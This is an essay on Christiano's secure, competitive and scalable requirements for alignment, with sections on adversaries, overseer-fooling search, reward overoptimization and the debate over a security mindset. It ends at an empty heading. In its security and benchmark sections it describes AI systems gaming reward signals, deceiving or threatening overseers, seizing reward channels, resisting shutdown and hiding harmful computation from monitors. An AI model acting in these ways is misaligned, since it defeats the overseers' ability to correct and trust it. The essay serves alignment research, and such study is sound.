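# Secure, Competitive and Scalable: The Three Requirements of Early Prosaic Alignment Research

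## Prosaic AGI and the origin of the three requirements

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people in charge of them want. Between 2015 and 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that any alignment method should meet three requirements. It should be secure, so that the system behaves acceptably even when an adversary influences its inputs or environment. It should be competitive, so that an aligned system costs little more and performs little worse than an unaligned one. And it should be scalable, so that the method keeps working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful.

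Christiano wrote several of these essays while finishing a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data. He received the degree in 2017 and went on to the AI company OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on the alignment of language models (Filan, 2021). He framed his requirements for a scenario in which engineers train advanced AI rather than design its behaviour.

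### How training produces behaviour

Machine learning replaces much of hand programming with a search. Engineers choose a large family of candidate programs, called models, and a way of scoring them, then run an algorithm that searches the family for a high-scoring model. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0. The crudest search plays every candidate against every other and keeps the best. Families of useful size are far too large for that, so practical methods mostly start with one candidate and improve it in small steps.

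Researchers call a model that chooses actions a policy, meaning a learned rule that turns inputs (such as a board position, a camera image or a question) into actions. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the policy's actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that score higher. Engineers choose the reward function and accept the policy that training produces.

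That arrangement is only as good as the reward. In *Scalable AI control*, on Arbital, a website that carried a copy of his blog, Christiano imagined a user who asks a learner for something and presses a button to reward it when it succeeds. He thought this would be a fine approach with the systems of the day. But if the learner became a much better party planner than its user, the user could reward only plans that looked good, which might not make for a good party. Worse, training favours whatever gets the button pressed, so a capable enough learner might deceive or threaten the person holding it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, attributes problems of this kind to a wrong objective function. It classes the resulting harm as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design.

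A policy can also fail when the reward is good. Training improves performance on the training distribution, the range of situations the system meets while learning. Christiano warned in 2017 that a model can behave arbitrarily badly outside that range. Suppose every opponent in training opens in the centre of the tic-tac-toe board. Two policies that answer this opening equally well earn the same score, so the score gives no basis for choosing between them, though one may be hopeless against an opening in the corner. The same can happen within the training distribution, in situations so rare that failing in all of them barely lowers a policy's average score.

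### The 2016 case for working on prosaic AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas. Christiano called an AGI "prosaic" if people might build it by scaling up known techniques, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. In November 2016, he expected that a superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, because other known frameworks would need new ideas to exceed human performance.

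Christiano illustrated the danger with an autonomous organisation that has no people in it, is run by reinforcement learning and is rewarded for profit. It might sell cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it might also lobby governments and extort or manipulate anyone in its way. While such organisations are weak, the law can govern them, and shareholders can collect the profits as long as they control the hardware and the reward signal. Christiano worried about what would happen once the organisations became too powerful for their owners or the police to control. He saw no ready way to make a prosaic AGI represent the shareholders' interests. In his view, researchers knew how to optimise a concrete, easily calculated signal but not how to use that ability to carry out human wishes.

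In 2016, before anyone had built such a machine, Christiano argued for starting work on alignment because waiting would teach researchers very little. People who built prosaic AGI would learn which architecture works and pick up many training tricks and some experimental data, but by definition they would learn nothing fundamentally new about intelligence. The alignment problem would therefore look much as it already did. He allowed that having the system might make the work several times more efficient, but he did not believe it would take the field from having no idea how to proceed to having an answer.

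He also bounded how much not knowing the details could slow alignment research. Even if the right alignment method depends entirely on which of several designs wins, a researcher can bet on the most likely design, with probability *p*, and knowing the winner in advance would speed the work up by at most a factor of 1/*p*. With four equally likely designs, that is a factor of four, which is unpleasant but no reason to wait. The bound holds only if researchers can list the candidate designs beforehand. Nobody can do that for AGI in general, but the restriction to prosaic AGI excludes unknown unknowns by construction.

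Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. Someone forced in 1990 to write down a concrete way that AGI might work, he reckoned, could easily have given 10–20% to the same cluster of methods, and the decades since had been kind to learning algorithms fed with large amounts of data and computation. The figure is low for a research priority, and he did not rest the case on it alone. If AGI needed some new idea after all, it would probably still use many of the familiar techniques and share their problems. Timing mattered as well. AI that arrived soon was more likely to be prosaic, and he guessed, from simple diminishing returns, that an hour of alignment work counts for perhaps ten times as much if AI comes within 15 years than if it comes later. (In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, his timelines were 15%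 by 2030 and 40% by 2040.)

In the Arbital essay, Christiano guessed that doing nothing would turn out fine, because people would probably learn to build AI that does what they want by the time they could build powerful AI. He deliberately reasoned about worse trajectories, and even assumed that nobody would get any better at designing rewards, though he called that assumption implausible. He compared this to working on safety features for a future car. It would be silly for the engineer to say that no work is needed because the finished car will surely contain every reasonable precaution, since the precautions are there only because somebody worked on them. To the worry that alignment might prove very easy, he replied that researchers should then be able to solve it now, or at least name a candidate solution, and move on.

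### MIRI's doubt and Christiano's reply

The contrary view came mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. Christiano reported in 2016 that some researchers there thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed the most likely way to build an aligned machine was to first understand intelligence much more deeply than anyone yet did, and that humanity was in deep trouble if AGI came before that understanding. Three years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he still described their position as "probably impossible". He thought it came partly from a general belief that doing things right is much harder than doing them, and he admitted that his debates with MIRI had made little progress on the point.

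This is mostly Christiano's account of other people's opinion, so it should be treated with caution. A fairly optimistic participant in the forum thread *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?* conceded that he was answering a caricature of MIRI because the people there said so little about their views. In 2016, however, MIRI published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed eight research areas on how to keep increasingly capable learning systems aligned with their operators. Taylor, the lead author, spoke about the project at a conference that year, and in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* she called it plausible that future AGI would have much in common with present-day machine learning. MIRI therefore took the scenario seriously enough to assign researchers to it, and the disagreement was over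 the odds of success.

Christiano first replied that calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of, and that such claims are very hard to get right. He compared them to the claim that nobody can break into a given computer system. He had seen no argument against prosaic alignment that came near the rigour required, and he concluded that it was unwise to assign a high probability to its being infeasible.

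This argument seems right, but it only tells against confidence in failure and gives no positive reason to expect success. The comparison with computer security is also awkward for him. Under his own security requirement, researchers must establish that no adversary will find a way to make the system turn on its users, which is also a claim about everything anyone might try. If such claims are so hard to establish, a secure alignment method will be hard to certify for much the same reason that its impossibility is hard to prove.

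What optimism he had came mainly from experience with algorithms. He told AI Impacts that many randomly generated algorithmic problems are impossible, and that most of the rest can be solved with one, ten or a hundred years of effort. Cleanly stated problems that are possible but still resist a huge effort are rare, he said, though he named factoring large numbers as something close to one. On this basis he saw at least a one-in-three chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance. The weight this argument deserves depends on whether alignment is a cleanly stated problem, and he granted that messier problems can take a great deal of work.

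Christiano had another argument, which does not depend on who is right about feasibility. If aligning prosaic AGI is impossible, nobody can catch up on alignment after building it, and the only protection left is coordination among the people who could build it, who would have to agree not to. Its impossibility would be among the most important facts anyone could learn about AI, and trying hard to solve the problem is a good way to find out. Christiano thought AI researchers would probably need strong evidence of infeasibility before they made a serious move to another approach.

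In the 2019 conversation he distinguished between different things "infeasible" could mean. Researchers might discover that no perfectly scalable mechanism exists for turning an arbitrarily sophisticated AI into an equally sophisticated aligned one. He did not find this especially damning, since people might still manage it nearly all the time, and he would want to know how large the remaining gap was. At the other extreme, they might learn that nothing of the kind will work and that any AI built by extending existing techniques will kill everyone. He agreed that this "sounds pretty bad", but he kept some hope that people who knew it would refrain from building such an AI. That hope depended on how they came to know, because a demonstration that convinces a broad group of people changes what they do. If the problem were hopeless and nobody could ever show it better than MIRI already had,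 his own pessimism would come close to MIRI's.

### The benchmark and its aligned analogue

If prosaic AGI is the target, researchers need a way to describe success before the AGI exists. Christiano offered one at a workshop the Future of Life Institute held for its grant recipients in January 2017, just before its Asilomar conference. The schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists his talk on 5 January, in a session on control and the management of uncertainty.

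*Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) starts from a benchmark AI, a system that people could build and would find useful but that is not guaranteed to be safe. The task is to use the benchmark's ingredients, such as its learning algorithm, to build a different system, called the aligned analogue. This system must be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and both properties must hold as the ingredients improve. Each possible benchmark poses its own problem, so a method that works for one kind of AI may not work for another.

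"Build safe AI" is a vague goal with trivial solutions, because a sufficiently useless machine is safe. Adding a benchmark makes the goal checkable, since we can compare the analogue with it and see how much the analogue gives up. In the driving example from Christiano's Arbital essay, the ingredient is a powerful learning algorithm, and the benchmark is a car that the algorithm trains to arrive quickly and smoothly without crashing. A cautious designer might instead use the same algorithm to copy a human driver. Even if the copy drove acceptably, it would reproduce the human's reaction time and wait hundreds of milliseconds to respond after the brake lights ahead came on. Better learning would only make it a more exact copy of a human, so it would fall further behind the benchmark as the algorithm improved.

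Christiano chose model-free reinforcement learning as his benchmark for the talk. In this approach, the system learns what to do directly from reward, without building an explicit model of its world. The key challenge was to produce a reward function worth optimising. One slide showed the skeleton of a program that imports a reinforcement learner from a module called "capabilities" and defines a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent", which takes a human expert as its input. The skeleton shows the division of labour: other people supply the learner and keep improving it, and the alignment researcher writes the function around it once. The function's body, left as an ellipsis on the slide, was to be a bootstrapping scheme in which the expert trains a weak agent, the two together work out better decisions than either would alone, and the process repeats.

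Christiano gave a practical motive. If researchers can produce aligned versions of whatever AI systems work, everyone is happy, though the slide qualifies this with an asterisk. If they can't, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI gains influence. This leaves a legal and political problem, and its difficulty depends on how close the researchers came to producing those aligned versions.

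### From "AI control" to the list of three

These texts use the phrase "AI control" where later writers would use "alignment". Christiano described *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which was supported by a Future of Life Institute grant, as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems. By control he meant getting AI systems to do what we want to the best of their abilities. He restated this as narrowing the gap between how well AI can serve our values and how well it can serve other values. He explained that this comparison makes sense because very different values share many intermediate goals, and we can measure performance on those goals.

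The terminology changed over the next two years. Christiano (2016), in *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, treated the three terms as names for increasingly specific problems. According to *Who else prefers “AI alignment” to “AI safety”?*, he still preferred "control" at that time for the intermediate problem of ensuring that an AI does not competently pursue the wrong thing, and he renamed his blog AI Alignment sometime before 2018. He later said that he changed his usage in 2017. "AI control" has since taken on a different meaning. *Don't call it AI alignment*, for instance, uses it for technical work that keeps humans able to control AI systems or restrict their capabilities, as distinct from work on giving those systems the right aims.

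The requirements came together piecemeal. The essay *Scalable AI control*, whose title the 2017 talk reused, is probably the oldest of the texts. Arbital's copy is undated, but in it Christiano refers to an earlier statement of the problem and not to ALBA, his bootstrapping proposal, which he published on 23 February 2016. In ALBA, each agent learns from a stronger overseer. Christiano's stated goals for it included low overhead and safe scaling, which correspond to competitiveness and scalability, though he had not yet set out a list of requirements. *Security amplification* followed on 26 October 2016 and proposed combining agents to make it harder for an attacker to find inputs on which they fail. *Prosaic AI alignment*, the source of the case for prosaic AGI, appeared on 19 November, the same day as the post on terminology.

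The explicit list appeared in *Directions and desiderata* on 6 February 2017, a month after the workshop. (The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, reposted the essay in January 2019.) Two items from the talk were only renamed. Near-equal efficiency became "competitive", and holding up as the ingredients improve became "scalable". The third changed in substance, from the analogue being aligned to its being "secure", which concerns how bad circumstances can get before alignment fails. On 11 March 2018, in *An unaligned benchmark*, Christiano returned to the talk's scheme and described a specific, possibly unsafe design that an aligned system would have to match.

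He knew he was asking for a lot. He wrote in 2017 that anyone could gloss over the three words as obviously unobjectionable, and that he would rather people object to the strong forms of the requirements than quietly accept milder ones.

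## The security requirement and the adversaries it covers

The strong form of the security requirement starts from the observation that many ordinary programs work well enough most of the time, and that people usually learn this by running them, without deep analysis. This evidence loses its value once somebody is trying to make the program fail. Christiano made the point in *Desiderata for AI alignment*, the half of his 2017 essay that sets out the requirements. He left open whether trial and error is a good way to build AI, but he thought it a bad way to do alignment research at that stage. He wanted methods that work "in the least convenient world", where nature behaves like an opponent.

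### What a secure system must never do

Christiano asked that an AI system never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt its users. He did not ask that it perform well on every possible input, which no system can do. The requirement applies only while the users still have physical control of the hardware and the training process, because anyone who controls those could replace the system with a hostile one.

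A self-driving car meets the security requirement even if it misreads a defaced road sign and takes the wrong exit or crashes. It violates the requirement only if some input makes it work against its passengers, for instance by resisting their attempts to stop it. A crash can kill people whatever the car was trying to do, but the requirement treats incompetence separately because people can usually notice and correct it, whereas a system that is trying to hurt them may also try to prevent the correction.

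The requirement also needs some limit on the attacker's strength, because a sufficiently powerful adversary can always win, if only by breaking the system's physical security. In a 2016 exchange with Christiano, the cryptographer Wei Dai hoped that alignment would not literally require robustness to adversarial inputs. Christiano answered that he would be happy with a system that held up against adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. Dai did not see how this limit helped. He knew two ways to make a computer system secure: prove that it is secure, or find its vulnerabilities before the attacker does. A proof would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best available AI", which seemed very hard to write. Searching for vulnerabilities fails against an attacker even slightly smarter than the searchers, because the attacker will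 find something they missed.

Christiano said that he had no solution or anything close to one, but he did name the property he wanted. The system should behave acceptably, with high probability, on any distribution of inputs that is sufficiently easy to sample from. We can put this a little more formally. Suppose an attacker has a fixed budget of computation and may use any method within that budget to choose an input *x*. If *B* is the set of bad inputs, the system is secure against that budget when

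Pr(*x* ∈ *B*) ≤ ε

for every such method, where ε is some very small number. Bad inputs may exist under this definition, as long as nobody can find one at a feasible cost. Passwords work in the same way, since a correct guess always exists and the protection lies in how long it takes to find. Christiano designed security amplification to work towards this property.

The phrase "for every such method" separates this from most engineering. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, which sets out the views of MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why using a distinction from mathematical logic. A bridge builder needs one design that stays up, while a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack within the opponent's reach. This makes the task harder and success harder to recognise, because surviving every attack so far gives only probabilistic evidence about untried attacks. Christiano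 accordingly held that a case for security needs argument and analysis and cannot rest on observation alone.

### Why Christiano set the standard so high

One of his reasons was that researchers facing an uncertain future can easily conclude that a method will probably be OK and turn out to be too optimistic. A worst-case standard makes this mistake harder to make because the researcher has to supply an argument, which other people can check for gaps before the AI exists.

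However, the standard may reject methods that would have worked. One commentary on the essay describes a scenario in which researchers spend several years on robustness and find neither a system they know to be robust nor a fundamental obstacle, yet every system they train in practice is robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Most of their work would then have been useless. The concern about wasted effort is fair, but the commentary offers no way to tell in advance that systems will turn out to be robust enough.

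Christiano also thought progress in AI might become too fast for trial and error. Developers normally release a product, see how it fails and repair it. That works if the failures are survivable and developers have time to learn from them before the next, stronger version arrives. The AI researcher Yann LeCun relied on this kind of repair when he said that one would have to be "rather incompetent" to build a machine without some mechanism for adding new terms to its objective when it behaved badly. Ben Pace criticised this remark in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He wrote that it is sometimes fine to fix a malfunction after it happens, but that if a government computer system is insecure, a powerful adversary is already inside by the time anyone notices.

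Christiano's final reason is that real attackers exist. He contrasted insecure software that handles modest sums under close human supervision with insecure software that has primary responsibility for enforcing the law. As people hand more consequential decisions to machines, an attacker gains more from finding a bad input. This reason would hold even if AI progressed slowly and researchers were never over-optimistic, so it is probably the least controversial of his reasons. It also justifies the weakest requirement, because protecting a system against criminals demands much less than protecting it in the least convenient world.

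### Attackers, a changing world and the system's own optimization

The requirement covers adversarial pressure from very different places, and the word "adversary" fits some of them better than others.

The clearest example of an adversary is someone outside the system who chooses its inputs. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini explained why image classifiers are so easy to attack. An engineer trains a classifier by gradient descent, computing how each small change to the model would affect its error and making the changes that reduce it. An attacker can use the same loss function and calculation, but change the pixels of the image to *increase* the error. The result is an image almost identical to the original that the model misclassifies. Carlini summed this up as "If you can train your model, you can attack your model", and said this surprised him as a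 security researcher.

A system trained on last year's situations will also meet new laws, new products and other AI systems, and nobody chooses these to defeat it. Christiano's standard nevertheless treats such changes as if an opponent had picked them, because nobody can list them in advance, and a method that survives the worst choice will survive whichever one occurs. Arbital illustrates a similar attitude with NASA engineers, who would fix a probe's operating system if they discovered that it would crash when seven planets lined up in a row. They would fix it however unlikely the line-up, because the probe's software is not supposed to crash at all. Such caution can be wasteful for a word processor, but it makes more sense when one failure is catastrophic and nobody can wait for it before making repairs.

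The AI's own optimization can also put pressure on its overseer or its reward, as with the learner that might threaten whoever holds its reward button. The classic example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI chooses actions to maximise the number that arrives on its reward channel, and Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that it would get even more reward by seizing the channel from its makers. This would involve no attacker or malfunction, because AIXI is defined to maximise that number.

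Christiano thought that alignment problems and security problems overlap almost completely. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, he claimed that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and vice versa. One of his reasons was that an attacker will probably engineer any serious failure that might arise naturally in advanced AI before it does. If so, researchers can study alignment through current attacks, which sound less exotic and which more people are willing to work on.

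A commenter gave two counterexamples to that reasoning. Suppose an AI fails only when its input contains a certain password. An outside attacker who doesn't know the password can't produce that input, but the AI may be able to recognise it. Or suppose the AI fails only when its input contains a hash collision, which is a pair of different texts that a hash function turns into the same short code. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct such a pair, yet the AI could behave well until one turned up. In both cases the AI has an advantage over outsiders, so it could pass every test against human attackers and still be dangerous. I think this shows that defending against outsiders is good practice for alignment but not a substitute for it.

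### How the 2018 benchmark could fail

Christiano's 2018 unaligned benchmark gives a concrete example of the AI's own optimization. Engineers train several systems in parallel. A generative model of the world predicts what the AI will observe after a given sequence of actions, and a reward function learns from human ratings to score these sequences. A policy proposes actions, and a value function estimates future reward.

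The policy and value function learn in roughly the way that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned to play. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible futures and spends more effort on the branches that look promising. At each step:

1. The policy suggests actions, and the generative model samples what might happen after each.
2. The reward function scores the imagined sequences, counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.
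3. The search uses the scores to find a better action than the policy would have chosen alone.
4. Training adjusts the policy to predict that better action directly, and adjusts the value function to match what the search found.

The improved policy then guides the next search. In chess, the rules determine who has won, so each round makes the program better. The benchmark has no such rules, and a learned prediction of human ratings takes their place.

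If a city used the benchmark to run its reservoir, human raters would look at proposed actions and the predicted readings from water-quality sensors. One plan might filter the water, while another releases a little clean water around each sensor and leaves the rest dirty. The predicted readings are the same and the second plan is cheaper, so a rater who doesn't understand the chemistry may prefer it. Better learning would not help, because even a reward function that predicts the ratings perfectly would repeat the rater's mistake. The danger grows as plans become too complicated for people to follow, since raters can then judge only by the predicted results.

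The benchmark can also learn the wrong goal in training. Even if the raters have become good at judging reservoirs, the policy might have learned to pursue something that went along with high ratings during training, such as keeping the operators satisfied, and might continue to pursue it when it no longer leads to high ratings. Christiano's greatest worry here was a policy that seeks influence. In a later essay that Pace quotes, he pointed out that such a policy would score well in training, because doing what the training rewards is a good strategy for gaining influence. He said he did not know how often training would produce such a policy.

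Finally, the search can find errors in the learned reward function. The function may be accurate on nearly all the sequences people have rated but score a few strange ones, unlike any they have rated, far too highly. In the reservoir example, a rater would reject such a plan at once, but a search for the highest score is likely to find it. Engineers can have raters judge the plans the search finds and retrain the reward function on those ratings. This corrects the errors found so far, but a stronger search may find others.

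### How search makes rare errors likely

A low error rate seems as if it ought to protect against this, and some arithmetic explains why it may not. Suppose that an overseer scores possible actions, and that 1 action in 10,000 fools the overseer into giving it a top score that no honest action gets. If the AI looks at *n* actions picked at random, the probability that at least one of them is a fooling action is

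1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*.

With *n* = 10, the probability that at least one action fools the overseer is about 0.1%, so an AI that considers ten options and takes the best will almost always take an honest one. With *n* = 100,000, we should expect about ten fooling actions, and the probability of at least one is about 99.995%. Since the AI takes the action with the highest score, it will almost certainly take one that fools the overseer. The overseer is equally good in both cases, so testing it on random actions would show the same 0.01% error rate each time, and we could not tell from the test which AI was safe to use.

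Improving the overseer helps, but a larger search can cancel the improvement. To bring the risk down to 1% for a search over 100,000 actions, the overseer's error rate must fall a thousandfold, to roughly 1 in 10 million. At that error rate, a search over 100 million actions would again be expected to include about ten that fool the overseer.

The calculation's simplifying assumptions could make its estimate of the risk too low or too high. It treats the search as a series of blind draws, but tree search concentrates on branches that already score well, and an attacker using Carlini's method can calculate which way to go. Both may find a fooling action in far fewer tries. A weak AI, however, may be unable to come up with any plan that fools its overseer, no matter how many it considers, in which case the chance is zero until the AI improves. Researchers have since measured reward hacking,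 in which trained systems exploit errors in their rewards, so the problem also occurs outside this example with its invented numbers.

Security also depends on whether the optimization targets the overseer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR AI, considers a main AI system and a "helper" system that checks or trains it. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if training maximizes the helper's output, or if the main system has situational awareness, meaning that it has information about what it is and how people are testing it. Exploitation is less likely if the training goal has little to do with the helper's output, for example when the helper is a tool that inspects the main system's internal workings and plays no part in its reward. The 2018 benchmark is a case where exploitation is more likely, because the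 entire search optimizes for the score.

### Whether training is an adversary

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, questioned whether computer security is a good model for alignment. Yudkowsky recommends a "security mindset", the habit of asking how a design could fail. Pope thought this advice relied on intuitions from computer security being good predictors of which alignment research will be hard or valuable, and he saw no reason to believe they are. Most fields are not like computer security, and a researcher training an AI to have good values usually faces no intelligent opponent looking for flaws to exploit.

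In the discussion that followed, Pope said that the laws governing training are not "thinking back". He accepted that a misaligned AI would think back, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he thought the real research question was how to build an AI that doesn't game its specifications, and he believed the field had made enormous progress on it. His example was the language model RoBERTa. With little pretraining, it fits a small set of examples using superficial shortcuts. After more pretraining on general text, it tends to use the linguistic rule that the examples were meant to teach.

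One participant agreed that training itself is neutral but argued that the program it finds may reason against its developers. Whether it does depends mostly on the scoring rule and the training data. This participant thought that few choices of these produce aligned AI, so developers need the security mindset while they are making the choices, before any adversary exists.

Pope is right that gradient descent has no malicious intent, but much of Christiano's concern still applies. The 100,000 draws in the search example aren't an intelligent opponent either. They lead to a bad action because something selects for a flawed score, so the security requirement applies even without malice. Pope's point does affect how hard the problem is, because a human attacker studies a defence and adapts to it, while a training process optimises whatever score its designers gave it, on data they selected.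 Pope thought the basic remedy for a learned bad habit was to avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions. He added that this isn't easy, especially since modern methods often use learned reward functions whose exact contours their creators don't know, a description that fits the benchmark's reward function very well.

He also argued that training a network on an objective almost never produces a network that wants to maximise it. Language models predict text without wanting to predict it well. He compared this to water, which runs downhill but never digs out a lakebed to get lower. If he is right, we have less reason to assume that a trained policy will look for ways to raise its own reward. The argument doesn't apply to the benchmark's tree search, though, because engineers wrote it to look for the sequences with the highest predicted score.

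A similar argument took place in the comments on *AI safety mindset*. A critic distinguished two problems that the article treats together: a system optimised for X may achieve X and leave us unhappy with the result, or it may pursue some other goal, Y. The critic thought it defensible to assume that maximisers might maximise very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence. A reply argued that enough hill-climbing over a sufficiently general space of programs does produce this, as when evolution selected for reproductive success and produced humans, who mostly pursue other things.

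Pope rejects the analogy with evolution. Evolution could change only the genome, which sets up a person's learning process, and each generation then learns its values afresh. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights in which an AI stores what it has learned. This seems to me a good reason not to estimate the odds of misalignment from human history. It doesn't provide another estimate, though, and Pope and his critics disagree largely about how often training will produce an AI that reasons about how to get around its safeguards.

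### Avoiding the adversary instead of defeating it

Yudkowsky objects for the opposite reason. He takes adversaries very seriously and concludes that a plan that requires defeating a superhuman one has already gone wrong. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that, by design, the human operators and the AI should never come into conflict. If we don't want an AI to use the internet, we should first think about how to build one that wouldn't try to do anything there even if it had access. Cutting the connection is still sensible as a fallback, just as a nuclear power plant has a containment shell in case the core melts down, even though nobody expects it to.

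An AI that looks for a way past its barriers is running a search that would be disastrous if it succeeded. To be sure that the search will fail, the people who built the barriers must have thought of every kind of strategy the AI might consider. Arbital gives the example of a program that guards a dangerous action with a password and answers every attempt with "Yep" or "Nope". Its builder proves mathematically that it can give no other answer and locks the machine in a fortress. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer. The program compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker can measure these delays and work out the password piece by piece.

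If human attackers can do this, Yudkowsky doubts that any defence would hold against an opponent as far above us as we are above mice, and he would rather not face one. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, edited a week after Christiano published his list of requirements, Yudkowsky therefore says that designers should immediately ask how to keep each proposed safety measure from setting the AI against them. If the measure is an off-switch, they should first ask how to build an agent that doesn't mind people using it.

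Christiano's requirement is closer to Yudkowsky's principle than it may look. Christiano asked for an AI that never tries to hurt its users, whatever input it receives, rather than for containment strong enough to hold a hostile AI. This also requires that the hostile search not run. The two disagree about where to begin. Christiano started with a powerful optimizer that people might build anyway and looked for an aligned version of it. Under Yudkowsky's principle, using that optimizer as the benchmark is already a mistake, because a search for the highest human rating is partly a search for ways to fool humans.

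The principle is also hard to carry out, as the Arbital article acknowledges. Suppose we give an AI a goal and add a term that makes it want its off-switch to exist. It may then want nobody to press the switch. If we add that it should want the switch pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to influence what people want. If we make it want to shut down once someone presses the switch, it may build another agent to finish the job. It is also difficult to build an AI that never thinks about the switch, because the best explanation of the world it observes includes the switch. The article says these difficulties arise because useful searches tend to contain smaller searches we'd rather not run, and it calls the problem open. Anyone who claims to have solved it will need to argue that no harmful search remains.

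Pace's contrast between useful and secure systems bears on how hard that is to know. He was answering a view he quotes from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, that people who understand AI better will build AI that does what they want. Pace agreed that this holds in ordinary engineering, but thought it fails where much more powerful optimizers may exploit whatever people build. He imagined prison staff who have the inmates do chores. If the staff start watching office block 17, they can reward good work there and punish plotting. The work improves, but inmates who had planned to dig a tunnel from block 17 dig it from block 18 instead. Similarly, developers who can read part of what a network computes may get more useful behaviour out of it while harmful computation moves to a part they can't read. Partial transparency is then evidence of usefulness but little evidence of security.

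The prison analogy assumes that the inmates already want to escape, and Shah's reply to Pace addressed that assumption. Because security is so difficult, he thought it better to prevent strong adversarial optimization from arising. Researchers might align systems slightly smarter than themselves and use those to help align the next ones, so that no optimizer gets far ahead of the people and machines overseeing it. They would still need great confidence in their methods for detecting problems, but no powerful optimizer would be working against those methods. Shah described the goal as very low failure rates in the absence of adversarial optimization, because a random failure could produce an adversary that would then be hard to remove.

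This is easier than security against a superhuman opponent, but still hard. If each of 100 successive systems independently had a 1% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Shah's reply also assumes that AI improves gradually, and he said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump. After a jump, the first system to fail at random could be an opponent far stronger than anyone who had to deal with it. Christiano had a similar situation in mind when he warned that progress might become too fast for trial and error.

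## Evidence on how trained systems fare against optimization

The earlier example of a search that finds fooling actions used invented numbers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI ran a similar search against a real reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train language models to score well with reward models, and the experiment measured what happens when that training goes too far.

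### A proxy reward under growing pressure

Collecting enough human judgments for the experiment would have been too expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) served as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

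They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, much as in the earlier search example. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the answers the new policy gives and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is than under the old policy. Their distance variable is its square root:

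*d* = √KL(new policy ‖ initial policy)

For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is simply log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives *d* ≈ 2.4, and picking the best of 60,000 gives only *d* ≈ 3.2. The gold reward *R*, measured from the initial policy's average, followed these curves:

Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

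Here α governs the early improvement and β governs how quickly further optimization eats into it. The researchers fitted both numbers separately for each method. Under the first curve, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best choice is to sample about 1,400 answers, and it would take about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. The second curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. (It can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

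The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000. But a KL distance that is safe for best-of-*n* sampling is a poor guide to what is safe for reinforcement learning, and vice versa, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL for a similar change in reward.

Noise in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any increase in the proxy score is then real and the other half comes from selecting answers whose noise happens to be high, so the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does. For the gold score to fall, something else must go wrong, and Gao and colleagues expected this to be mostly a change in the kind of answers the proxy has to judge.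 For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps or does harm. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers in other experiments, even where people would have preferred short ones.

The experiment measured a mild version of the reservoir problem. The researchers said their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that are. Using a gold model also leaves out a source of error, since real human labels can differ from what people want.

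### What better evaluators can buy

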